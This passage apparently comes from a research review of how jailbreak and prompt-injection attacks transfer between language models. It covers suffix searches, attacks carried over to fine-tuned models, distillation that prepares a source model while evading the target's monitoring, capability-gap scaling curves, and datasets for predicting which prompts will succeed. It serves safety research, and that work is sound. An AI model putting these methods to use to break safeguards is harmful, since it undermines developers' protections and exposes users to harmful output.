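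Fitting attacks to a model may still be useful despite the small loss. These models were easy to break, and on the main recipe about 8.5% of prompts were never refused. The top tenth therefore consists largely of prompts that nearly always work, so choosing different ones can improve the results only slightly. Choosing the right prompt could matter far more on a model that refuses almost everything, but this experiment doesn't show how much more.

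The profiles can also identify which run a model came from. For each of the 75 runs, the team used one post-trained model as a reference and tried to match the other to it by correlation. They identified the right run every time with all the prompts and 98% of the time with 50 random prompts (chance is 1 in 75). Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was harder. Even with all the prompts, they got only 24 of 50 right (chance is 1 in 25).

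A tester could try to use such a fingerprint to identify the base model behind an unnamed service, but the 98% figure applies only when the reference and unknown models have had the same kind of post-training. When the team changed the safety data, they still matched all 12 models they tried, but they needed thousands of prompts, and the correct match sometimes scored only slightly higher than the next candidate. With 50 prompts, only 14% of matches were correct.

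### How far the result reaches

With a correlation of 0.811, two runs on the same data still share about two thirds of the variation in their profiles (0.811² ≈ 0.66). Most of what a tester learns from one model therefore applies to the other, though the best template often changes.

The data also affects how often models break. Data recipes accounted for 49% of the variance in overall success rates, pretraining runs for 32% and post-training seeds for 19%. These shares are imprecise. The range for data recipes is 12% to 70%, and under a second judge, pretraining runs accounted for more of the variance than data recipes did. Testing one model from each of two recipes misidentified the safer recipe 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Testing three pretraining runs instead of one reduces the standard error of a recipe's average from 3.4 percentage points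 to 2.0.

Safety training can matter more than whether models come from the same run. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in post-training with the same number from other public sources. Models from the same run but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.814 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The finding about runs therefore holds only when post-training is the same, which is rarely true of two commercial releases.

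Almost all of that drop came from one benchmark, WildJailbreak, whose training prompts had been part of the original safety data. The correlation was 0.390 on its test prompts but 0.821 on the human-written templates, which is slightly above the figure for different runs with the same safety data. This is likely because safety training changes a model's weaknesses most on prompts that resemble its examples and leaves many other weaknesses in place.

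Model size is the other main limit. The same pattern appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, but nobody has repeated the experiment on models anywhere near the size of commercial ones, because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. The judge also labeled many refusals as compliance, although human labels on four of the models gave the same ordering.

The 150 models also resemble each other more than commercial models do, since they share an architecture and a post-training method. Their average correlation with OLMo 2 1B, which the research institute Ai2 pretrained separately and post-trained with almost the same method, was 0.636. The correlation between two models from different developers is therefore probably lower than the 0.779 found for models trained on different data.

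### What fine-tuned models inherit

Many companies fine-tune a released chat model instead of pretraining their own. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the company's own task. Anyone can download the original model and look for attacks on it, even if the company keeps the fine-tuned version private.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well such attacks carry over from a model to its fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned each of eight released models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. They call the original models pretrained, but all eight had already been through safety training. The fine-tuned versions still refused nearly all harmful requests made directly.

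Tan and colleagues ran the suffix search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 on both the original models and their fine-tuned versions. Suffixes made on the original models broke the fine-tuned versions 9.4% to 39.6% of the time, depending on the model. Suffixes made on the fine-tuned versions succeeded 29.6% to 70.2% of the time. An attacker with only the original model therefore achieved between a third and just over half of the success rate of an attacker with access to the fine-tuned version. The true transfer rate is higher, because the results for the first group include suffixes that never worked on the original.

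That is a much larger loss than Chang and colleagues' study would suggest, since models from the same run agreed almost perfectly in that study. The difference is probably due to the attacks. Chang and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a suffix search can overfit to the model it runs on, and even light fine-tuning changes that model's weights.

Suffixes from the original model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than suffixes from unrelated models did. Tan and colleagues then designed an attack that exploits this relationship. They fine-tuned several copies of the original, recorded which suffixes still worked on the copies, and trained a simple classifier to recognise such suffixes from the original's activations. On a fine-tuned model not used to train the classifier, it was right about 75% of the time when it used activations from the deeper layers of Llama 2 7B.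 A search guided by the classifier's predictions broke the fine-tuned versions 62.6% to 89.0% of the time.

For all eight models, this was higher than the success rate of the ordinary suffix search on the fine-tuned version. The new attack also used a different search method, so the comparison does not show that knowing the original model helps an attacker more than access to the target. An older attack with a similar method and direct access to the target did better than the new attack on four of the eight models. The attacker's copies also went through the same fine-tuning procedure as the targets, which a real attacker would have to guess.

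Further training on human preferences didn't remove the weaknesses. When Tan and colleagues added it after fine-tuning, the guided attack's success rate fell by 5 to 13 percentage points but stayed above 50% on every model. The rate barely changed on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Suffixes did not always work best on models fine-tuned from their source. Those from one Qwen model worked better on fine-tuned DeepSeek models than on fine-tuned versions of that same Qwen. With the guided attack, suffixes from an original model unrelated to the target often succeeded more than 60% of the time. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from the suffixes' general strength, s(x), and a shared origin adds to that success.

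*Snare* (2026), a paper on countering suffix attacks, seems to contradict the LoRA result. In three model families, suffixes that worked on the original model never worked on its LoRA-adapted version. But suffixes that the search produced on the adapted version also failed on it. The adaptation appears to be part of the defence, so these failures show that the adapted models resist this kind of search, not that a fine-tuned model loses the original's weaknesses.

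Tan and colleagues also tested their own defence. Before fine-tuning, a company secretly rearranges and rescales the original model's weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. On four models, this cut the guided attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. A suffix that worked on the original must still work on the rearranged model, since the two give identical answers. The protection can therefore arise only during fine-tuning, and may depend on how the company does it.

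### Suffixes within and across model families

Developers usually release a family of models in several sizes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested whether attacks on a small member of a family also work on the larger ones. The attacks were indirect prompt injections against agents rather than jailbreaks, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

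The researchers ran the suffix search on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to find strings to place before and after the instruction. They optimised some strings for a single task and others for many tasks at once, then tested both kinds unchanged on seven other models.

| Model attacked | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
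| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Strings for many tasks did worse on the source model but better on every larger Qwen model. This fits the idea that a narrow search picks up details of one model and one situation. The drop from the source to the other Qwen models is probably smaller than it looks, because Hofer and colleagues chose 20 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal where the attack had already worked on Qwen3-4B. Across all 80 pairings in their main experiment, the attack succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23% to 24% of the time.

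Some of the success on the larger Qwen models may not be due to the strings, because every injection also contained the attacker's instruction in plain words. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, but almost never in the other two groups of tasks.

Hofer and colleagues conclude that the strings are largely specific to a model family. The very low rates on GPT-5 are weak evidence for that, because GPT-5 was generally hard to break. An attacker model that wrote injections and refined them against GPT-5 succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. Even a string that suited GPT-5 as well as it suited Qwen might therefore have succeeded only a few percent of the time.

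A fairer test of family differences would use targets that are about equally easy to break. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) includes a small example with jailbreak suffixes. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 3B succeeded against it 17.8% of the time. Suffixes made for Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of similar size from another developer, succeeded against the Llama model 13.8% of the time. That is a drop of less than a quarter, proportionally smaller than the drop for the single-task strings between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B.

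If the Qwen3 models do share weaknesses of their own, post-training is a more plausible cause than pretraining. Models from different runs of the same recipe correlated at 0.814 when they had the same safety data, but at only 0.470 when it differed. The Qwen3 models can't share a pretraining run, since models of different sizes need separate runs. Shared pretraining data is a weak candidate because it added little in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

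## Predicting transfer from similarity and capability

Models with a common training history tend to share weaknesses, but testers rarely know a commercial model's history. Researchers have therefore looked for measurable predictors of whether an attack will transfer to a new target. The attack's strength on its source model and the similarity between the source and target models both help. General capability also helps, but much less when the models come from different developers.

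### Strength and similarity

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. A language-model judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

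A prompt's strength is the mean score of its responses, and its success is the highest score. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.8, the prompt's strength is 0.08 and its success is 0.8. For nearly one prompt in five, at least one response scored 0 and another scored 1, so scoring only one response would have been unreliable.

To measure how similar two models are, the team gave both 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the models' activations about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one.

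Suppose we keep only three neighbours for one instruction. The neighbours are B, C and D in one model and B, C and E in the other. Two neighbours appear in both lists and four appear in at least one, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. With lists of 100, a similarity of 0.5 means the models share about 67 neighbours per instruction, while two unrelated models would share about one. Using harmless instructions keeps the measure from just reflecting which requests both models refuse.

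Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts whether it breaks the target, counting a success score of at least 0.5 as a break. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if the prompts that broke the target had strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on the source, and those that failed had 0.5 and 0.1, the successful prompt has the higher strength in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

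The team averaged the AUROC over both directions for each pair of models. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so low similarity doesn't mean attacks will fail to transfer.

General prompt strength, s(x), probably explains many of those dissimilar pairs. The 33 strategies ranged from weak to strong, and a strategy that works on most models will rank high for both models in almost any pair. In an extreme example from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a paper on using small models to protect large ones, a prompt made for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 also got an unsafe response from a model with 125 million weights.

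AUROC also measures how well the prompts are ranked, not how many of them transfer. Suppose 5,000 prompts break the source and only 100 of them break the target. If those 100 are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is close to 1, although 98% of the prompts fail on the target. A tester with a similar source model therefore learns which prompts to try first, but not how many will work.

Similarity correlated more strongly with AUROC among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 pairs, four of them within the Llama or Qwen family. Models in the same family have similar activations, but they also share much of their training data and safety training, so the correlation alone can't show that similar activations cause transfer.

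### Making the source more like the target

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made some source models more similar to their targets by distillation, or training one model to imitate another's answers. They trained each source on its target's answers to harmless instructions only, and added some of the source's own refusals to preserve its safety training.

| Source model | Target it imitated | Increase in similarity |
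|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 27B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10–0.12 |

The increase from 0.28 to 0.42 means the two models went from sharing about 44 of 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The change is large, because few of the original pairs had a similarity above 0.5. Distillation between Llama models of different sizes hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already about as similar as their sizes allowed.

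Transfer rose after distillation in all three pairs. The team took the prompts whose strength on the source exceeded a threshold and averaged their success scores on the target. This average was higher after distillation at every threshold they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. Suffixes optimised on the distilled source also transferred better than those optimised on the original source. The team show these gains in charts without giving numbers, so the effect of distillation on transfer is harder to quantify than its effect on similarity.

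The distillation experiment is better evidence than the correlation that similarity causes transfer, but distillation may also have changed how easy the source was to break. If the source became more robust, only stronger prompts would pass the threshold, and those would transfer better to any target. If it became less robust, weaker prompts would also pass, and the experiment would understate the effect of similarity. Training the source on a third model's answers and then testing transfer to the original target would help separate the effects of similarity and robustness.

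Transfer also didn't follow similarity closely during training. Similarity rose sharply at first and levelled off, but the transfer curves had different shapes. The authors suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, not quirks of individual models. This is too strong if it means that models have no weaknesses of their own. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a model's best prompts lost about 7% of their success on a model from a different pretraining run, but less than 1% on one from the same run. Both results are consistent with models sharing a large part of their weaknesses and similarity affecting how much of the rest transfers.

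The distillation result means that an attacker can prepare a better source model without sending the target any harmful requests, so monitoring for them would miss this preparation. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check its answers.

### Which suffixes transfer

Similarity describes a pair of models, so it can't explain why one suffix transfers and another from the same source model doesn't. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied how suffixes change a model's activations to explain this difference. For each of four models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B), they ran the suffix search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the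 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

Most of the study is therefore about transfer between requests on the same model. It tested transfer between models only from Llama 3.2 to Qwen and from Qwen to Llama 3.2. A language model judged the answers, and human judgments of 2,000 responses matched its judgments 98.65% of the time.

The team calculated each model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations on which refusal depends, by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then measured three properties:

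- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the activations for the bare request, without a suffix, lie along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction, away from refusal.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

A regression estimated how the odds of success change when one property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. The last column gives the share of the variation that the properties explain together.

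| Suffixes from → tried on | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | × 21 | × 0.28 | × 1.3 | 69% |
| Vicuna → Vicuna | × 32 | × 0.01 | × 0.5 | 50% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 | × 37 | × 0.25 | × 0.8 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 → Llama 3.2 | × 2.9 | no clear effect | × 1.7 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen | × 3.8 | × 0.28 | × 1.7 | 35% |
| Qwen → Llama 3.2 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | 4% |

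Suffix push was the only property that clearly raised the odds of success on all four models when each was tested with its own suffixes. In the regression for Qwen, a typical suffix has about a 3% chance of success on a typical request, and about 39% if its push is one standard deviation above average. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the chance only from 0.14% to about 0.4%.

A suffix was slightly more likely to work on a request similar in meaning to the one it was made for, but this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

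Results between models depend heavily on direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, but Qwen was also much easier to break with its own suffixes, so the difference may only reflect Qwen being less robust in general. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that the regression had little data, and the lack of a clear effect of push in that direction doesn't show that push is unimportant.

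Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these properties affects how often suffixes succeed. When they rephrased requests to lie further along the refusal direction, suffixes worked slightly less often, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also altered the search to favour suffixes with a larger push. The best of six settings raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%, but two did worse than the ordinary search. Push therefore seems to have a causal effect, but a much weaker one than the regressions suggest.

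The finding agrees with Chang and colleagues' evidence that the refusal direction accounts for about half of the difference between training runs. The finding is less useful for predicting attacks on closed commercial models, because measuring push requires activations, which their developers don't provide.

### The gap in capability

Anyone can look up a model's score on a public benchmark, even when its weights are secret. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used one model to attack another and asked how well the two models' capability scores predict the attack's success. The attacker model writes new prompts for each target, whereas the other studies in this section move a fixed prompt from one model to another.

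The team removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would act as attackers, then tested them on up to 29 targets, for more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used up to four published methods that imitate human red-teamers and made about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The team counted a request as a success if any attempt worked, and kept the best method's result for each pair. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law.

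An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. The authors suggest that persuasion may draw on the same abilities, but note that a correlation can't show this.

For each target, they fitted a curve to the capability gap between attacker and target:

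gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two scores are equal. Success follows an S-shaped curve. It is low when the attacker is far weaker than the target, rises quickly as the gap narrows, and levels off near 100%.

The published fit for Qwen 2.5 72B has k = 2.05 and b = 2.83, and the model scores 0.63 on the exam. Against an attacker that scores 0.21, such as Vicuna 7B, the gap is −1.86 and the curve gives a success rate of 27%. Against the strongest attacker in the study, which scores 0.62, the gap is −0.04 and the rate is 94%.

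The shape also held on a second set of 50 requests about more dangerous subjects, although all the attackers succeeded more often there. The curve for the Qwen 2.5 family predicted results fairly well on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which the team hadn't used to fit it.

The value of b differs greatly between targets. When attacker and target have equal scores, the fitted curves give success rates of 94% for Qwen 2.5 72B, 39% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2% for Llama 2 13B. Without b, the gap would therefore be of little use in predicting attack success against a new developer's model. Panfilov and colleagues are cautious about comparing families for this reason. They treat the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B as outliers and attribute their unusual robustness to heavier safety training.

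Even with a separate k and b for each target, the curves explained on average 60% of the variation in success rates, and only 29% for OpenAI's o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two are among the most capable targets in the study, so the curves fit poorly for the targets that matter most in forecasts about future models.

The curve also has no interaction term. It predicts how often an attacker will break a target, but not which prompts will do it. Two targets with the same score, k and b get the same predicted success rates even if entirely different prompts break them.

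### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to forecast how well human attackers will do against future models. They represented a human attacker by an exam score of 0.898 and assumed that this score will stay the same as models improve. The curve then predicts that human attacks will succeed less often as models overtake people.

The size of the predicted decline depends heavily on how one defines the gap. The team also tried defining it as the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, which explained 62% of the variation, compared with 60% for the difference in logits. They preferred the difference in logits because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models.

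The two definitions give very different forecasts for a future model that scores 0.99. The logit gap for a human would be −2.42, which is larger than the distance between the study's strongest attacker and Vicuna 7B (1.81). With the ratio, the gap would be −0.10, less than a tenth of the distance between the same two attackers (1.08), and even a perfect score would only move it to −0.11. The logit definition therefore predicts that people will fall far behind, while the ratio predicts that they will hardly fall behind at all. The team didn't have the data to determine which is right.

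Results from later models match the direction of the forecast. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that models have become much harder for people to break. But the forecast attributes the decline in successful attacks to capability, and developers also improved their safety training in those years. On the benchmark of hidden instructions that Schneier quotes, attackers broke GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as often as Claude Opus 5, a difference that is hard to explain by capability. These results are also only a rough check on the forecast because they come from tests of prompt injection, while its curve came from jailbreaks.

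The forecast also assumes that a model's general capability is a fair measure of its attacking skill. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for a weaker model trained specifically to attack others.

### Capable models that break easily

Across developers, a model's capability can be only loosely related to its robustness. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks succeeded about 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5. The same pool of people attacked both models, so differences in attacker skill can't explain much of the gap.

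*SoK* shows the same thing for jailbreaks, in tests of 13 attacks on ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded 61.9% of the time on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, which is more than 30 times as large and two years newer. They succeeded only 16.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out before Qwen3-235B.

The choice of attacks doesn't explain this. One of the 13 attacks, in which a second model refines a prompt over several rounds, is one that Panfilov and colleagues also used. It succeeded 79.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, 80.0% on Qwen3-235B and 16.5% on o1-mini. The survey suggests that o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks because their developers taught them to reason about safety rules and tested them heavily before release.

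These results are consistent with the S-shaped curve, which applies to one target at a time. But they mean that a tester can't use benchmark scores to decide which of several developers' models is most vulnerable.

A model's average robustness doesn't predict which attacks will work on it either. The 13 attacks succeeded less often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) than on Qwen 2.5 Max (35.1%), but one attack, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, worked 79.5% of the time on Claude and never on Qwen.

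The survey also measures how concentrated each attack's success is by squaring each model's share of the attack's total success and adding the squares. With ten models, the result is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, and 0.16 is about what an attack would score if it worked equally well on six models and never on the other four. By this measure, none of the published attacks is specific to one or two models. But researchers usually publish attacks that work on several models, so the result is weak evidence about attacks designed for a single target.

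### Transfer between unequal models

To compare transfer, the survey used each of the 13 attacks to generate prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B), then tried the prompts on three target models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). It also reports a transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. A ratio above 1 means the prompts worked better on the target than on the model they were made for.

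Three attacks had an average ratio above 1. The survey attributes this to sources that were better defended than the targets. That difference surely contributes, but the average ratios exaggerate its effect. The table below compares the published ratios with a simpler calculation, which divides an attack's average success on the targets by its average success on the four sources in the survey's main test.

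| Attack | Success on sources | Success on targets | Published average ratio | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text that steers the start of the answer | 74.3% | 43.4% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Persuasion techniques | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Prompts that a second model refines in rounds | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Reordered text | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| Requests split into parts | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |
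| Encoded requests | 29.3% | 3.7% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

With the simpler calculation, every attack in the table works less well on the targets than on the sources. The two calculations give different ratios because a source where an attack almost never works can dominate an average of ratios. For example, splitting the request into parts succeeded 49.5% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If 11.4% of the prompts from each source worked on the targets, the ratio would be 0.23 for DeepSeek and 4.6 for Claude.

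Neither calculation isolates how well the prompts fit a particular model, because both ratios also depend on the general robustness of the source and target. A better measure would be the success rate of the transferred prompts divided by that of prompts generated by running the same attack directly on the target. The target's general robustness would then affect both rates, so the ratio would be closer to measuring what an attacker loses by preparing on a different model.

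## The data needed to learn a model's vulnerability profile

Similarity and capability scores roughly predict how often attacks will succeed on a new target, but not which prompts to send. To learn which prompts to send, an attack generator needs data from earlier attempts, including failures as well as successes, with several responses to each prompt.

### What to record

A useful dataset has one record for each attempt, with these fields:

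| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact text of the prompt | Small changes in wording can change the success rate |
| Attack type and harmful request, stored separately | The strength of a template differs from the difficulty of a request |
| Exact model version, and the service that ran it | A company can change the model behind a name |
| System prompt and sampling settings | They change the success rate of the same model |
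| Full response | Another judge can score it later |
| Judge and its verdict | Judges make different mistakes |
| Author of the attack | One person's prompts tend to be alike |
| Whether a filter blocked the prompt | The filter belongs to the service, not the model |

The system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts. The rate of successful attacks ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, depending on the system prompt.

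Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per test item at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. That was enough to compare models' overall scores, but a single response gives each prompt a 0 or a 1 instead of a success rate. A prompt that works 30% of the time at a normal temperature would probably look like a failure.

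In APort Vault, providers' filters blocked 582 attempts, 538 of them on GPT-6 Astra. Uchibeke counted these as attempts without a payment, which is reasonable for anyone who uses the models through those providers. But an attack generator that learns from the blocked attempts is partly learning about the filter, and the same model could behave differently without that filter.

The author field matters when testing a predictor, because it can score well just by recognising near-copies of one person's prompt that appear in both the training data and the test data. Successful attacks can be concentrated in a few sessions, as at APort Vault's Levels 2 to 4, where only 24 of 790 contest sessions produced the 140 forbidden payments. The test data should therefore come from people, templates or requests that the training data doesn't contain.

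A dataset doesn't need every combination of template and request. The 91 templates and 300 requests in Chang and colleagues' study could form 27,300 prompts, but the team used only 1,212. Each template appeared with an average of about 13 requests, which was enough to estimate the template's strength separately from that of the requests.

### Why successes alone are not enough

Many public collections of jailbreaks contain only prompts that worked, so they can't show how often each type of attack succeeds. Suppose such a collection has 40 role-play prompts and 10 code prompts that broke the same model. If people tried 1,000 role-play prompts and 20 code prompts, the code prompts succeeded 50% of the time and the role-play prompts only 4%, even though the collection has four times as many role-play prompts.

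A program trained only on successful attacks sees the same label on every example, so it can fit the data perfectly by predicting success for every prompt on every model. It also can't learn how two models differ, because the data don't show whether a prompt missing from one model's list failed on that model or nobody tried it.

Successful prompts are still a good starting point if testers replay them on every model and record all the results. Testers should also replay some prompts that failed originally, since these may work on other models.

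Too many failed attacks are also a problem. At APort Vault's Levels 2 to 4, only 0.18% of attempts led to a forbidden payment, so most records show only that a model resisted an attack, as nearly every model does. In item response theory, the information that one response gives about a model's general safety is a²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the attack succeeds and a is how sharply the prompt separates models. For the same a, a response to a prompt that works half the time is nearly 140 times as informative as a response to one that works 0.18% of the time.

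### How many responses are enough

If a prompt's true success rate is p, the standard error of a rate estimated from n independent responses is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 20, this is about 0.11. Halving the error takes four times as many responses.

| Responses per prompt | Standard error at a true rate of 0.5 | Highest plausible rate if every response is a refusal | Expected correlation between two identical models |
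|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 45% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 14% | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.99 |

The third column is the upper limit at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Twenty refusals in a row are therefore compatible with a prompt that works one time in eight. To show that a prompt works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 refusals in a row.

The last column is based on the reliability of about 0.945 that Chang and colleagues measured with 20 responses. If a single response has reliability r, n responses have reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), so a reliability of 0.945 at n = 20 gives r = 0.46. Two identical models would therefore appear only moderately correlated if each answered every prompt once, as in the contest replays. The correlation would probably be even lower for models that refuse almost everything.

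Comparing two models on one prompt is harder than measuring either of them. With 20 responses from each model and true rates near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.16, so only a gap of about 0.31 or more can be distinguished from noise. Across 3,212 prompts, up to about 160 could show such a gap by chance even if the models were identical. Comparing whole templates is safer, because a template tried with 13 requests has 260 responses and its average has a standard error of about 0.03.

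Chang and colleagues' full grid of 3,212 prompts, 150 models and 20 responses per prompt needs 9,636,000 responses. This was feasible because the models were small. For each model, generating and judging the responses took less than two hours on one GPU, even with about 3,000 extra prompts.

Tests of large agents take far more computation. APort Vault's agents used about 5,300 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, and its two judges together used almost as many. At that rate, a grid of the same size would take about 51 billion tokens before any judging. Adding one model to an existing grid takes 64,240 responses, so sharing data avoids most of the computation.

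### When the judge is wrong

Automated judges can be wrong often enough to change a study's main numbers. Chang and colleagues used one that put the average success rate on their 150 models at 0.528. Two of the researchers then labelled 400 responses by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had identified 97.7% of the real successes, but only about 53% of the responses it counted as successes were real. Multiplying the judged rate for each source of prompts by the share of its judged successes that were real lowered the average to 0.278.

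The judge's true positive rate (TPR in Chouldechova and colleagues' formula) was 0.977, and its false positive rate (FPR) was about 0.37. The human labels were uncertain too. The two labellers disagreed 28 times over whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and the same labeller chose refusal in 27 of those cases.

Uchibeke checked two language-model judges against the record of executed payments. Each judge read every transcript and decided whether the attack had worked. Grok 4.6 recognised 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes, and Mistral Medium 3.5 recognised 64.4%. Mistral missed 3,356 outcomes, but there were only 140 forbidden payments at Levels 2 to 4, so almost all of its misses came from the other levels. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well either judge recognises a payment obtained by trickery.

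If a judge has the same true positive rate and false positive rate on every prompt and model, the measured attack success rates shift but the ranking of the prompts stays the same. Errors that depend on both the model and the prompt are more harmful, because they look like weaknesses of that model.

Suppose models X and Y are equally vulnerable, and a role-play template and a code template each work 20% of the time on both. X refuses code prompts by writing a harmless program, and the judge wrongly labels 40% of those refusals as successes. The measured rate for code prompts on X is then 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.52, while the other three rates stay at 0.20. An attack generator trained on these labels would learn to send code prompts to X. If the same judge scored the test, the same error would make this strategy appear to work.

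In Chang and colleagues' data, the judge's errors may differ by model. They labelled nearly 300 responses from each of four models by hand. The judge gave two of these models the same success rate, 0.493, but the human labels gave 0.267 and 0.339. The gap between the two human-labelled rates is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be chance.

Judge errors can also make related models look more alike than they are. Models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, so a judge tends to make the same mistakes on both. On the same four models, the correlation between models from the same run exceeded the correlation between models from different runs by 0.203 with the judge's labels and 0.156 with human labels. The difference between these two figures could also be chance.

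Correcting the judging errors separately for each model takes many human labels. The 400 labels average fewer than three per model across the 150 models. To estimate what share of a model's judged successes are real, with a standard error of 0.05, people would have to label about 100 of them, or 15,000 for all the models. Tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as payments, don't need these labels, but most harmful advice leaves no outcome that a program can check.

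### Predicting which prompts will work

With enough data, a program can learn to predict whether an individual prompt will succeed. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, did this for three target models. They used one attack method to write 75 prompts for each of 80 harmful questions, then sent every prompt to each target 20 times, which produced 360,000 responses.

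Because success rates varied so much by topic, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decide which of two prompts for the same question would succeed more often, rather than to predict the rates directly. They trained it on 60 questions and tested it on the other 20. They also trained it to decide which prompt was less likely to get a short refusal.

| Target model | Correct about which prompt succeeds more often | Correct about which prompt avoids a short refusal more often |
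|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | 73.5% | 79.2% |

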